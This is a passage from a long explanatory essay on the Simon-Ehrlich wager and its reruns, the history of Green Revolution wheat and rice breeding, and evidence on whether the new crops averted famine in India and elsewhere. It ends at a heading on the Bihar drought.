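Pooley and Tupy changed the measure of price by dividing the dollar price of the metals by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the working time needed to buy the basket. On this measure, which they call a time price, Simon wins 54.2% of the ten-year bets between 1900 and 2019. His share rises to 69.9% when they apply the war clause and discard every bet that ended while the United States was at war. This second step is hard to defend, because they count the War on Terror as a war, and the rise in metal prices in the 2000s had much more to do with factories and cities in China than with fighting in Afghanistan.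 Counting it removes years when metal prices were soaring, which were among Ehrlich's best.

| Rerun | Adjustment to prices | Bets compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | Whole basket, 99 windows, 1900–2008 | Ehrlich wins 61.6% |
| Our World in Data | Consumer prices | Each metal separately, calendar decades since 1900 | About even |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hourly pay | Whole basket, 110 windows, 1900–2019 | Simon wins 54.2% |
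| Pooley and Tupy, without wartime endings | Hourly pay | Whole basket, 73 windows | Simon wins 69.9% |

The choice between adjusting for consumer prices and adjusting for wages matters more over longer periods. From 1900 to 2019 the dollar price of the basket rose about thirtyfold while hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal in 2019 as in 1900. Adjusting for consumer prices shows whether metals became expensive compared with other goods, while adjusting for wages shows whether people could afford more of them. Simon and Ehrlich agreed to use consumer prices, so Pooley and Tupy have not really rerun their bet. But Ehrlich expected scarcity to make people poorer, and the growth of wages is good evidence against that.

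Ritchie thinks a decade is too short to test either theory, because recessions, cartels and politics can hide any trend. She found that since 1900 prices had moved up and down around a fairly steady level, while annual production of copper grew 40-fold and of nickel 250-fold. This record counts strongly against the idea that the world was about to run out of these materials. It supports the part of Simon's theory that most economists accept, that shortages lead to new supply, which brings the price back down. His bolder claim, that materials end up cheaper than before, holds only if the price is measured in hours of work.

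Even the long-run results depend a little on which commodities are included. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner 2025) uses an index of 42 commodities compiled by the economic historian David Jacks. The index fell during the 1980s, so Simon would also have won with this much broader basket. In 2024 the index was still below its 1980 level, although copper and chromium had become more expensive. Jacks finds a modest upward trend in the index since 1950.

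Pessimists have won some other public bets of this kind and lost others. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet $5,000 that the price of oil would more than triple, to over $200 a barrel, by 2010. It averaged $80, according to Sabin. Simon himself bet in 1996 that timber would become cheaper over five years, and conceded after one year. The climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a skeptical colleague, Hugh Ellsaesser, when 1990 became the warmest year on record. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows reports that Ellsaesser thought Hansen had "lucked out."

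### The rematch that never happened

Simon wanted to bet again. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet him $1,000 on each of 15 trends, predicting that all of them would get worse between 1994 and 2004. They predicted a warmer climate, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air, less cropland and firewood per person, smaller tropical forests, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. The closest they came to predicting mass famine was a bet that farmers would grow less rice and wheat per person.

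Simon refused all 15. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is then asked to bet on the condition of the track. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, disease and food intake. He also expected some kinds of pollution to rise while a country was poor and fall once it became rich, so ten years of rising pollution would not have contradicted him.

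Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) worked out in *Care to Wager Again* who would have won the wagers. *Truth Serum*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, gives their scores. By 2004, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven wagers and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. On the latest data available to the researchers, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, again with three uncertain. AIDS deaths, for instance, had risen by 2004, as predicted, but later fell steeply.

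Simon would have won nearly every bet on the measures he preferred. Average life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994, had reached 68.7 ten years later, and stood at 72.6 by 2018. People ate more calories and, counting farmed fish, 7% more fish per person by 2004. He would have lost only on skin cancer. Desrochers and colleagues concluded that events had largely supported his optimism, although by their own count he would have lost the bets he was offered.

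Both men chose measures that suited them. Even a believer in steady progress could have predicted that cropland and firewood use per person would fall. Cropland per person was almost bound to fall because the population was growing faster than anyone could clear land, and families stop burning wood when they can afford gas or electricity. Life expectancy had been rising for decades, so it was a very safe choice for Simon. Some of the environmental measures, though, had more to do with welfare than the condition of a running track does. Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* reprints Ehrlich and Schneider's reasons for their choices, in which they described other species as working parts of "humanity's life support systems". Life expectancy in 2004 could not show whether a loss of species will eventually harm people.

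### Goods without a price

In *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, published on Legal Planet days after Ehrlich's death in March 2026, James Salzman uses the second offer to argue that Ehrlich was in many respects the winner. Salzman, a professor of environmental law who was Ehrlich's friend for thirty years, concedes that Ehrlich lost the original bet on metal prices. He recalls Ehrlich admitting that he had not known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how strongly markets push commodity prices down.

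But a stable climate, clean air and biodiversity are public goods, which nobody owns or sells. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, so anyone who finds more can make money. The buildup of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere does not by itself raise any price, so an inventor who could remove the gas has no customer unless governments create a price, for example with a carbon tax. Salzman concludes that the wager cannot support the slogan "Leave it to the market" for problems like these.

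He is right about the gap in Simon's theory. Simon often pointed out that American air and water were getting cleaner, but Sabin attributes much of the improvement to regulation that environmentalists such as Ehrlich had demanded. The law that took lead out of petrol was a response to a warning, and no shortage of clean air had already made removing the lead profitable. People who extend Simon's optimism to AI likewise need to explain what would prompt solutions to its dangers, as rising prices do for shortages.

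Salzman's argument gives much less support to Ehrlich's forecast of famine, because wheat, rice and fertiliser all have prices and farmers respond to those prices. Ehrlich's most famous prediction was about food, which was one of the areas where Simon's theory was most useful. Ehrlich was right that markets neglect some dangers, but famine, the danger he put at the front of his book, was mostly not one of them.

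### Metals and famine

Ritchie finds it odd that Ehrlich agreed to bet on metals, since so much of his work concerned food. Ehrlich later said that he had thought renewable resources more important but went along anyway. Simon's challenge had explicitly included grain. Ehrlich would probably have lost a bet on grain too, because the broad index of commodities also fell, but it would have been a better test of *The Population Bomb*.

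Even a bet on grain would have tested only part of the forecast. The famines of the 1980s in Ethiopia, Mozambique and Sudan all happened during the wager, but the price of tungsten did not reflect them. World grain prices would have revealed little more, because war and failures of relief did so much to cause the famines. Simon's mechanism, in which high prices lead to new supply, is also slow. It may produce a new mine or a better seed within ten years, but a labourer who cannot afford rice may die within weeks, as happened in Bangladesh in 1974 when the price rose.

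*Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, defends the usual reading by arguing that the bet was fundamentally about scarcity and living standards, and that prices were only a convenient, imperfect measure. Simon and Ehrlich saw it that way too, but an imperfect measure gives weak evidence. Suppose Ehrlich's theory gave an 80% chance that the metals would become more expensive over ten years, and Simon's gave 50%, roughly what the reruns suggest. A fall in price was then two and a half times as likely if Simon was right. Someone who had thought the two theories equally plausible should have moved to about 71% in favour of Simon's. That is a real shift, but the failure of the famine forecast was far stronger evidence against Ehrlich than any change in metal prices.

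The wager is weaker still as evidence about catastrophes in general. Metal prices move every year, so we can learn something about how they behave from a few decades of data. But a catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening in a given decade would not happen in most decades. It would also be a mistake to count the bet and the famine prediction as two separate failed warnings when working out a base rate, because Ehrlich based both on the same theory.

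### Two hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reads the story differently, as a lesson about forecasters. Over about twenty years he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average the experts did little better than chance. Tetlock found that their accuracy depended little on whether they were optimists or pessimists, and more on how they reasoned. He borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, while foxes combine several ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own fields, where their knowledge mostly helped them defend their big idea.

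The journalist David Epstein applied this to Ehrlich and Simon in *Range* (2019), a book about the advantages of broad experience. He presents both men as hedgehogs. Ehrlich was wrong about population but right about some of the environmental damage. Simon was right about food and energy, but wrong to claim cleaner air and water as a victory for his theory. Each kept collecting facts that suited him and grew more dogmatic. Sabin, whose history Epstein draws on, thinks the quarrel made both men's arguments worse because neither would concede anything. Simon went as far as to claim that people would learn to make copper from other metals and that the population could keep growing for thousands of years.

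Epstein's diagnosis fits the two men well, but he made it decades later, knowing what each had got wrong. Tetlock's finding is also an average over many experts and questions, and a hedgehog whose one idea happens to be correct can beat any fox. Simon came close to being such a hedgehog on metals and food. Still, Tetlock's results are a reason not to treat the winner of a single famous bet as a reliable guide to the next question. Simon applied the same theory in a bet on timber six years after he cashed Ehrlich's cheque, and he lost.

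## How were the high-yield crops produced, and why?

A charitable foundation and several governments paid for the breeding of the new wheat and rice, which began in 1943, 25 years before *The Population Bomb*. No company bred these crops for profit. Wheat and rice pollinate themselves, so a farmer who buys improved seed once can save part of each harvest to sow the next year, which leaves a seed company little to sell. Farmers did respond to prices when they decided to plant the new crops, as Julian Simon would have expected.

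### Why short wheat yields more

On worn-out soil, nitrogen fertiliser makes wheat grow better, but only up to a point. A traditional variety given a lot of nitrogen grows taller and carries heavier heads of grain, until wind or rain knocks it flat. Farmers call this lodging, and it spoils much of the crop. Borlaug said in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity* (1970), that lodging began to limit Mexican farmers once their yields reached about 4.5 tons per hectare.

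Breeders overcame this limit with Norin 10, an experimental Japanese wheat. Its ancestors were a short Japanese variety called Daruma and a high-yielding American one, according to *Q&A*, an introduction to modern crop breeding. Norin 10 carries two genes that shorten the stem. Wheat stems lengthen when the hormone gibberellin causes the plant to break down proteins that restrain growth. A small mutation in each gene produces a cut-off version of such a protein that the plant does not break down, so the stem stays short. One gene reduces a plant's height by 15–20% and both by about 40%, according to *The 160 bp Insertion in the Promoter of Rht-B1i*, a genetics paper. Breeders usually use only one, because both together stunt the plant too much.

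A short plant also puts less of its growth into the stem and forms more grains, which are slightly smaller. *Stacked mutations in wheat homologues of rice SEMI-DWARF1* describes the resulting yield as similar to or higher than that of tall wheat. Most of the genes' benefit therefore comes when farmers add fertiliser. Borlaug estimated that each kilogram of nitrogen gave about 10 extra kilograms of grain with the old tall varieties and 20 to 25 with the new ones.

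### Two harvests a year

The Mexican wheat programme began by tackling stem rust, a fungus that could destroy whole fields just before harvest. In 1943 Mexico was importing more than half of its wheat. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Food & Prosperity* describes the first trials, in which scientists infected 700 varieties with rust and replanted the 500 that survived. They found that Mexican wheat ripened early but caught rust, while American wheat resisted rust but ripened late. Norman Borlaug, who joined in 1944 as a plant pathologist, had to combine early ripening with resistance.

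To breed a new variety, a breeder crosses two parents and then keeps only the best plants from each generation until their offspring are uniform. At one generation a year, this can take most of a decade. Borlaug grew two generations a year. He sowed wheat in autumn near sea level in the north-western state of Sonora and harvested it in spring. He then took seed from the best plants to the highlands near Toluca, ten degrees of latitude further south, for a summer crop. His director, George Harrar, objected to the expense and gave in only after their former professor, Elvin Stakman, told both men they were behaving like children.

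Borlaug used this method, known as shuttle breeding, to save time, but it also had a benefit he had not planned. Many wheats flower only when the days reach a certain length, which ties them to one latitude and season. The Sonora crop started growing as the days shortened and the Toluca crop as they lengthened, so plants that depended on day length did badly in one place or the other, and Borlaug discarded them. *The Wide Adaptation of Green Revolution Wheat* (Baranski, 2015) reports that Borlaug discovered in about 1960 how widely the surviving types would grow. Without this adaptability, Indian and Pakistani farmers could not have used Mexican wheat directly.

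Dwarf wheat came late in the Mexican programme. Borlaug began crossing wheat with Norin 10 in 1954, and Mexican farmers received the first dwarf varieties in 1961. Mexico had already become self-sufficient in wheat in 1956, so this must have been due to rust resistance, fertiliser and the government's irrigation schemes in the north-west. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Mexican Agriculture Program, 1943-1965* mentions the dwarf wheat just before self-sufficiency, which wrongly suggests that one led to the other. Farmers also planted more land. Mexico's wheat output rose sevenfold between 1943 and 1970 while its yield rose about fourfold, which implies that the area sown grew by roughly 75%.

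The same programme had much less success with maize, Mexico's main food. By 1963 farmers grew hybrid maize on less than 12% of the maize land. Maize plants pollinate one another, so farmers have to buy new hybrid seed every year. Most maize growers had small plots, no irrigation and little money to risk, whereas wheat growers in the north-west had large irrigated farms.

### The rice institute

Rockefeller officials also wanted a research centre for rice, but each government they approached would contribute only if the centre was in its own country, according to a history hosted by Juniata College. The Ford Foundation had money but no experience of agricultural research, so the two foundations worked together. In 1960 they and the Philippine government founded the International Rice Research Institute at Los Baños. Its breeders crossed a tall Indonesian rice, Peta, with a short one from Taiwan,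 Dee-geo-woo-gen, and released the result in 1966 as IR8. A different gene makes IR8 short by reducing how much gibberellin the plant produces.

An early report in Time said the new rice might raise average yields by as much as 800%. In the institute's trials, IR8 gave about five tons per hectare without fertiliser and nearly ten with it, when many Asian farmers harvested one to two. But it did not suit every region. Borlaug reported large gains in West Pakistan and only a modest effect in the monsoon areas of India and in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh.

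He gave these yields in his lecture, in tons per hectare:

| Crop | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, Mexican national average | 0.75 (1943) | Just under 3 (1970) |
| Wheat in Mexico, under ideal conditions | 4.5 | 9 |
| Wheat, well-managed Indian farm | 1 | 5 |
| Rice, well-managed Indian farm | 1.5 | 7 |

The Indian figures show what a farmer could achieve with the new seed, plenty of fertiliser and good timing. Most farmers harvested far less. In 1970 India produced 20 million tons of wheat from about 14 million hectares, an average of 1.4 tons per hectare.

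### From Mexico to India and Pakistan

Indian and Pakistani scientists began testing the dwarf wheat in 1963. In 1965 Pakistan imported 350 tons of seed and India 250 tons for trials on farms. India bought 18,000 tons in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 tons in 1967. Borlaug thought these purchases saved three to five years, and their size explains why. At a typical rate of 100 kilograms per hectare, 18,000 tons of seed is enough for 180,000 hectares. If that crop yields three tons per hectare and farmers keep all of it for seed, they can sow more than five million hectares the following year. By 1969–70 the new varieties covered about five million hectares in India.

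The first very large harvest came in 1968. Borlaug compared it with the 1965 harvest, a record in both countries, because a comparison with the drought years that followed would have exaggerated the increase.

| Wheat harvest, million tons | 1965 | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 12.3 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 20.0 |
| Pakistan | 4.6 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

The new seed needed fertiliser, water and suitable farming methods to produce these results. India's use of nitrogen fertiliser more than doubled, from 538,000 tons in 1964–65 to 1.2 million in 1969–70. In 1969–70, Indian farmers also drilled about 70,000 private tube-wells, narrow wells with pumps, which watered another 1.4 million hectares. About a quarter of the Mexican advice on sowing and fertiliser did not suit Indian and Pakistani conditions, so local scientists had to adapt it.

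Farmers had to borrow for much of this, and a fall in the price of grain after a good harvest could ruin them. In 1965 the Indian government set up a commission to recommend minimum prices. That year it also set up a Food Corporation to buy grain, so that farmers could count on a buyer. Borlaug considered a fair price, credit and reliable supplies as important as the seed. He estimated that the new wheat and the farming methods used with it raised a farmer's net income from $37 to $162 per hectare.

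Critics give the price policy even more weight. African Arguments' *New research further debunks legend of the Green Revolution* argues that higher state prices were probably the main cause of the wheat boom, because they led farmers to plant more wheat and less of other crops. If so, the wheat figures overstate the total gain in food. But a switch from other crops cannot explain why each hectare of wheat yielded more. The higher price and the new seed also reinforced each other, since a farmer with a guaranteed buyer had more reason to pay for fertiliser.

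### Why the Foundation went to Mexico

The Rockefeller Foundation's first reasons for working in Mexico had little to do with overpopulation. John Ferrell, one of its public health officials, was worried about poor nutrition and tried three times between 1933 and 1936 to interest its leaders in Mexican farming, but they declined. By 1941 the war had stopped most of the Foundation's work in Europe and China, and its president, Raymond Fosdick, needed somewhere else for it to work. The Roosevelt administration also wanted good relations with Mexico during the war. Henry Wallace, the US vice president and an expert maize breeder, told Fosdick that nothing would do more for Mexico than higher yields of maize and beans.

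Mexico's president, Manuel Ávila Camacho, wanted to modernise farming and strengthen the economy. He was more concerned with total production than his predecessor, who had redistributed land to peasants. The scientists also had a professional interest in plant disease. *Winds of Change* (Garnett, 2023) traces the wheat programme's origins to the fight against rust, whose spores the wind carries across the border with the United States.

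Population growth became part of the justification later. In 1948 the American ecologist William Vogt published *Road to Survival*, a bestseller about population growth and the exhaustion of the land. It later influenced Paul and Anne Ehrlich. By that year Fosdick had begun to link the Mexican programme to population growth. Vogt mainly wanted fewer births, and accepting his diagnosis gave no particular reason to fund plant breeding. But Foundation officials took up the same worry and proposed to grow more food per acre, which they were already trying to do.

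Georges argues that ideas about overpopulation motivated the Mexican programme from the start, and that private philanthropy served American diplomacy. The claim about diplomacy fits the events of 1941, but the one about population is harder to support, because both Baranski and the Foundation's own history date the adoption of the population argument to the late 1940s. The Foundation may play down its less flattering motives, but it openly describes its later use of that argument.

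### Communism and hunger

By the 1950s, fear of overpopulation had merged with fear of communism. *The Rockefeller Foundation and the green revolution, 1941–1956* (Perkins, 1990) concluded that the Foundation's scientists saw rapid population growth as the main source of both hunger and communist subversion. In a later book, Perkins named this reasoning "population-national security theory". According to the theory, overpopulation would exhaust a country's resources and cause hunger, which would lead to unrest and then a communist revolt. The revolt would threaten American interests and might lead to war. The Foundation's agricultural advisers made a version of this argument in a 1951 planning paper.

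In *The Hungry World*, the historian Nick Cullather likewise treats food as a central tool of American foreign policy after 1945, and he thinks the Foundation used Mexico as a stand-in for other poor countries. Baranski's archival research supports Perkins's account. She also quotes Paul Mangelsdorf, one of the three scientists who surveyed Mexico for the Foundation in 1941, as writing twenty years later that Malthus's first principle was "absolutely valid". Dean Rusk left the State Department to become the Foundation's president in 1952 and later returned as secretary of state. In 1966 he told Congress that food production was beginning to lag behind population in many parts of the world. Rusk was asking for money, so his testimony is weaker evidence of motive than the Foundation's internal papers.

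The Foundation approved the programme in 1941, too early for Vogt's book or the Cold War to explain it. The breeders had begun shuttle breeding and released rust-resistant wheat before Malthusian and Cold War fears became prominent in the Foundation's plans. Both fears were strong when the Foundation expanded to Colombia in 1950, India in 1956 and the Philippines in 1960. Malthusian fear therefore probably had little to do with starting the research, but it helped a good deal to spread it.

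Indian leaders did more than carry out an American plan. Some of them studied Soviet and Chinese farming as possible models, according to *Green-revolution epistemologies in China and India*. *Left Behind by the Green Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that India had also begun to centralise its crop research before Borlaug's wheat arrived. The government ordered 18,000 tons of seed in 1966 during a drought, when India depended on American grain and the food shortage was evident without a forecast.

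Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* came out in May 1968. By then Indian farmers had harvested most of that year's record wheat crop, which they had sown the previous autumn. The dwarf wheat, the rice institute, IR8 and the large seed shipments also came before the book, so it cannot have caused any of them. At most it helped to raise money for later research. If any warnings about population deserve credit for the new crops, they are those of the 1940s and 1950s.

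### Borlaug's own warning

Borlaug shared much of Ehrlich's fear. In his Nobel lecture of December 1970 he called the Green Revolution a "temporary success" that had given humanity "a breathing space". He said it could provide enough food for the next three decades if countries carried it out fully, but the success would not last unless they also curbed "the frightening power of human reproduction". He spoke of a "Population Monster" and calculated that growth of 2% a year would bring the world's population to 6.5 billion by 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.

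Kovarik describes this as agreement with Ehrlich, and the two did agree about population control, but they differed on food. Ehrlich had written that the battle to feed humanity was over, whereas Borlaug forecast that the gains in food production would disappear unless population growth slowed, and he expected people to slow it within twenty years. Growth did slow, though less than he hoped, so nobody can know whether the gains would otherwise have disappeared.

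He also thought the name "green revolution" might be premature or too optimistic, since the gains so far were confined to wheat, rice and maize, and mostly to irrigated land. He estimated that the world needed 30% more cereals to end hunger, but said even this would fail unless poor people could afford to buy them. Decades later, he wrote in an article for the FAO that some 800 million people were still hungry.

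### What the new crops cost

The breeders tested their wheat mainly on irrigated, well-fertilised land. Borlaug claimed that it would also do well on poor, dry fields, but Baranski concludes that it did well in many places, but only ones with similar growing conditions. Farmers who relied on rain gained much less, and larger farmers gained most. Perkins found that the Foundation's scientists had heard concerns about who would benefit before they started, and ignored them. The geographer Carl Sauer also warned early in the Mexican programme that it could destroy the diversity of local maize.

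In India the new varieties displaced most of the traditional wheat and rice. *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution* (Stubblefield, 2026) describes this as a serious loss of diversity that left crops more vulnerable. Borlaug replied to an early form of this criticism that the Mexican wheat resisted more diseases than the Indian types it replaced. Both points can be true, because even if a variety resists every common strain of rust, a new strain that overcomes its resistance can do enormous damage when farmers have planted it across millions of hectares. Borlaug knew this, and praised Indian breeders for quickly producing new varieties with different kinds of resistance.

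India also became far more dependent on chemical fertiliser, as The India Forum's *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* stresses. Short wheat wastes less nitrogen than tall wheat, but farmers used so much more fertiliser that the total nitrogen lost to air and water still rose. Higher yields did save land. At the old yield of about a ton per hectare, India would have needed nearly eight million more hectares to grow the extra 7.7 million tons of wheat it produced in 1970.

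The most serious damage is to groundwater in Punjab, the north-western state at the centre of India's wheat boom. Farmers there dug wells for the new wheat and later took up rice, which needs much more water and which few of them had grown before. The government bought both crops at guaranteed prices, and the state supplied cheap, and eventually free, electricity for pumps, so farmers had little reason to save water. India's Central Ground Water Board estimates that Punjab now extracts more than one and a half times as much groundwater each year as rain and canals replace. As the water table falls, farmers need deeper wells and stronger pumps, which the poorest cannot afford. Dwarf wheat did not make this depletion inevitable, since governments kept paying farmers to grow crops that need a lot of water long after the shortage of the 1960s had passed.

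## Would there have been mass famine without them?

Economists estimate that without the new crops, poor countries would have had much less food and their people would have been much poorer and sicker. But these are not estimates of famine deaths, because whether a bad harvest kills people depends on prices, lost work, disease and what governments do. Many popular accounts nevertheless treat the famine Ehrlich predicted as certain and credit the Green Revolution with preventing it.

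### The missing harvest

In 2003 the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin published a much-cited estimate, *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*. They used a model of world food markets to compare what happened with what would have happened if poor countries had kept the crop varieties of the mid-1960s. With the older varieties, less grain would have reached the market, so its price would have risen, farmers would have ploughed more land and poor families would have bought less. They estimated that by 2000 food prices would have been roughly a third to two thirds higher, and 30 to 40 million more young children would have been malnourished. A later review, *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health*, gives the loss of calories as around 11–13%.

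This would have been a serious loss, but food supplies would still have grown. By the FAO's figures, people in developing countries had an average of about 2,680 calories a day in the late 1990s. A 13% cut leaves about 2,330, still more than they had in the mid-1970s. But an average can hide people who have almost nothing. This kind of market model also always settles at some new price, so it could not have shown a famine whatever numbers went into it.

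Gollin later revisited the question with historical data in *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021). Breeders released high-yield varieties of wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, beans and barley in 1979, and millet, sorghum and cassava in the early 1980s. The paper used these dates to separate the effect of the seed from other changes. It first compared crops within the same country and year, across 90 developing countries. A drought or a new road affects most of a country's crops, so if wheat yields start growing faster than millet yields soon after the new wheat arrives, the seed is the likely cause. Before the release dates, yields of the crops that breeders later improved had followed the same trend as those of other crops. Afterwards, yields of the improved cereals grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster.

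The three economists then weighted these gains by each country's crop mix in the early 1960s. For example, if improved rice gained 1.3% a year from 1966 and improved cassava 0.9% a year from 1984, a country that began with 80% rice and 20% cassava would have gained about 67% by 2010, and a country with the opposite mix 37%. By 2010 the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44% in the average country in the sample, before counting the land and labour that farmers moved into the improved crops.

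Most of this gain came too late to have prevented a famine in the 1970s. Ten years after its release, an improved crop yielded on average only 9% more relative to other crops, and the gain took forty years to reach 75%. The gain in Indian wheat came faster but was still modest at first. India harvested 7.7 million tons more wheat in 1970 than in 1965, or about 14 kilograms per person. Orville Freeman, the US agriculture secretary, had feared that the drought of 1965 alone would cut consumption by 22 kilograms per person. Losing the extra wheat would have hurt badly in a dry year, but less than the loss Freeman had feared.

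### Income and births

Gollin and colleagues also found that before 1965, incomes in countries that mainly grew wheat, rice and maize, the crops that improved early, were rising about as fast as elsewhere. From about 1975 they rose faster. The economists calculate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. Without any Green Revolution it would have been 51% lower, but they call this scenario somewhat implausible, since commercial breeders or national institutes might eventually have made similar discoveries.

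The income estimates are less certain than those for yields. Many of the countries that grew rice and wheat were in Asia, and some, such as South Korea, industrialised quickly after 1965 for reasons that had little to do with seed. The estimates may therefore include growth that seed did not cause, even though countries grew at similar rates before 1965. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz, Dar and colleagues, 2020) notes that the economist Jacob Moscona used a comparable method and found no gain in national income.

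Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left the developing world with 223 million more people in 2010. More people would have died young, especially infants, but parents would have had enough extra children to outweigh those deaths. This contradicts the Malthusian worry that more food would simply lead to more people. It also doesn't support the idea that the population would have been hundreds of millions smaller without the Green Revolution.

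Their most extreme scenario looks much more Malthusian, though. With no Green Revolution at all, yields in 2010 would have been between a quarter and a half higher than in 1964, while the population, growing at 2.3% a year, would have been 2.8 times as large. On the same land, food per person would have roughly halved from an already low level. Farmers would have cleared more land and governments would have imported more grain, but it is hard to see how they could have filled such a large gap. The method measures gradual differences between countries, and it is probably unreliable when used to remove the whole Green Revolution for half a century. Still, the calculation gives good reason to think that poor countries could not have managed indefinitely with the old varieties. Ehrlich's forecast was about the next ten or twenty years, when the gap would have been far smaller.

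### Infant deaths

Von der Goltz and colleagues studied how the new crops affected child survival. They used surveys in which women aged 15 to 49 gave the birth dates of all their children and the dates of any deaths, covering about 600,000 rural births in 37 countries between 1961 and 2000. No survey had recorded which seed each village planted, so the researchers estimated it from the local mix of crops and the national spread of modern varieties. If a village grew 60% rice and 40% millet, and half the country's rice but none of its millet was modern, they would count 30% of the village's cropland as modern.

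They then found that infant deaths fell faster than the national trend in places where this share rose faster than the national trend. Switching entirely to modern varieties lowered the risk of dying in the first year by about seven percentage points. They estimated that the actual spread of these varieties lowered it by 2.4 to 5.3 points. Infant mortality in the sample fell from 18% in the early 1960s to 8% in the late 1990s, so the new crops may account for between a quarter and a half of the decline. Fenske, Mirza and Kala (2018) studied India, where infant mortality fell from 164 to 67 per thousand births between 1960 and 2000. Von der Goltz and colleagues cite district-level research on India with results close to their own.

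The evidence is weaker for South Asia, where people most expected famine. Nearly three quarters of the births in the main sample were in Africa, where the new crops spread least. The combined estimate for Bangladesh, India and Nepal is large, but so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. It disappears when the researchers add Cambodia and the Philippines. Boys benefited more than girls. In countries where far fewer girls than boys went to school, the researchers found no clear benefit for girls, which suggests that some families gave the extra food or money to their sons.

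These surveys would also be poor at detecting a famine. Only women alive at the time of the survey could report their children's deaths, so a famine that killed whole families would leave little trace in the data.

The university of one of the researchers announced the result under the headline *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World*. That figure is roughly right if the low end of the range, 2.4%, applies to every birth. Women in poorer countries had somewhat over four billion children between 1961 and 2000, and 2.4% of four billion is about 100 million. The true total would be lower if the effect only reached that size as the varieties spread. Even half of it would exceed the toll of any recorded famine. But the deaths that the new crops seem to have prevented were ordinary infant deaths, which happened in poor villages every year, in good harvests as well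 as bad.

### The billion lives

The same press release says, without a source, that people credit the new crops with saving over a billion people from starvation. The number usually traces back to the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's 1997 profile of Norman Borlaug in *The Atlantic*, which says that Borlaug's kind of agriculture "may have prevented a billion deaths". Easterbrook gave no calculation, and he was comparing the outcome with the mass starvation that books such as *Famine 1975!* had predicted. Later writers repeated the number without the "may".

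Some of Borlaug's admirers claim much less. Borlaug created the World Food Prize, and Kenneth Quinn, then president of the foundation that awards it, called him "the man who saved millions from famine and death in India and Pakistan". IATP, a farm-policy institute, quotes Quinn in an article that criticises the foundation.

A billion deaths between 1968 and 1997 would mean about 34 million extra deaths a year, when around 50 million people a year were dying from all causes. None of the studies of the new crops implies anything close to that. The claim that the new crops feed about 600 million people has a better basis. If they supply 11–13% of the calories of nearly five billion people, that is enough for the whole diet of about that many. But losing an eighth of everyone's food would not kill an eighth of the people. Most would eat less, and the poorest would become more vulnerable to disease.

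### What Johnson and Gandhi agreed

Pielke made his case that the famine was a false alarm more fully in a 2019 paper with Björn-Ola Linnér. They call the averted famine a "political myth", meaning a story about which policies caused which results that can shape later decisions even without good evidence. Official warnings came well before the drought. Pielke recounts that in 1961 the US Department of Agriculture reported that 1.9 billion people in poor countries had inadequate diets, and saw little chance of a solution soon. Such warnings gave officials a ready explanation when India's harvest failed.

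His main example, taken from the historian Nick Cullather, is Johnson's meeting with Indira Gandhi in March 1966. American farmers grew more grain than they could sell, and since 1954 the government had shipped the surplus abroad under the Food for Peace programme, partly to win allies against communism. Johnson wanted to use this grain to support India's industrial development. At the meeting, American officials wanted an account of India's need that "shouldn't be such as to frighten people in India" but would seem real in the United States. According to the record Pielke quotes, the Indian delegation said that "the need must be somewhat overplayed" to get a response in the United States. They suggested presenting 1966 as "the year in which famine was averted".

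The two governments were discussing how to present an averted famine before the second monsoon had failed, and two years before the first very large harvest of dwarf wheat. This timing is evidence of where the story came from. It also means the new wheat cannot have saved India in 1966, however serious the danger was.

But officials also exaggerate dangers that they believe are real, especially when they need money from a legislature. Freeman, however, was less alarming in public than in his secret telegram to Johnson. When reporters asked him how India could manage with 11 million tons of grain to cover a shortage of 17 million, he replied that Indians would "just eat less" and predicted hunger but no starvation, according to the transcript at the American Presidency Project. He does not seem to have been inflating the crisis for the press, although his mild forecast assumed that the grain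 would arrive.

There was also independent evidence of a shortage. The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine* describes how Lester Brown, a young analyst at the US Department of Agriculture, pieced together whatever data he could find in India in 1965 and projected that the harvest would fall at least 10 million tons short of the 95 million the Indian government thought it needed. India imported about 10 million tons of grain in 1966 and nearly 9 million in 1967, most of it American. President Johnson released the grain in small instalments to press the Indian government to spend more on farming. In his February *Special Message to the Congress on Food for India*, Johnson (1967) spoke of helping India "stave off the threat of famine" and of "the cruel mathematics of hunger".

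American diplomats in Delhi were by then much more hopeful about India's farms. In a telegram since published by the State Department, they defended their report of an "unprecedented revolution" in Indian agriculture and said India was doing substantially better than they had expected. They sent it during the second drought, well over a year before Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*. The immediate danger was real, but so were the improving prospects for later harvests. It was easy to confuse the two, and Ehrlich projected the immediate danger into the future.

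### The drought in Bihar

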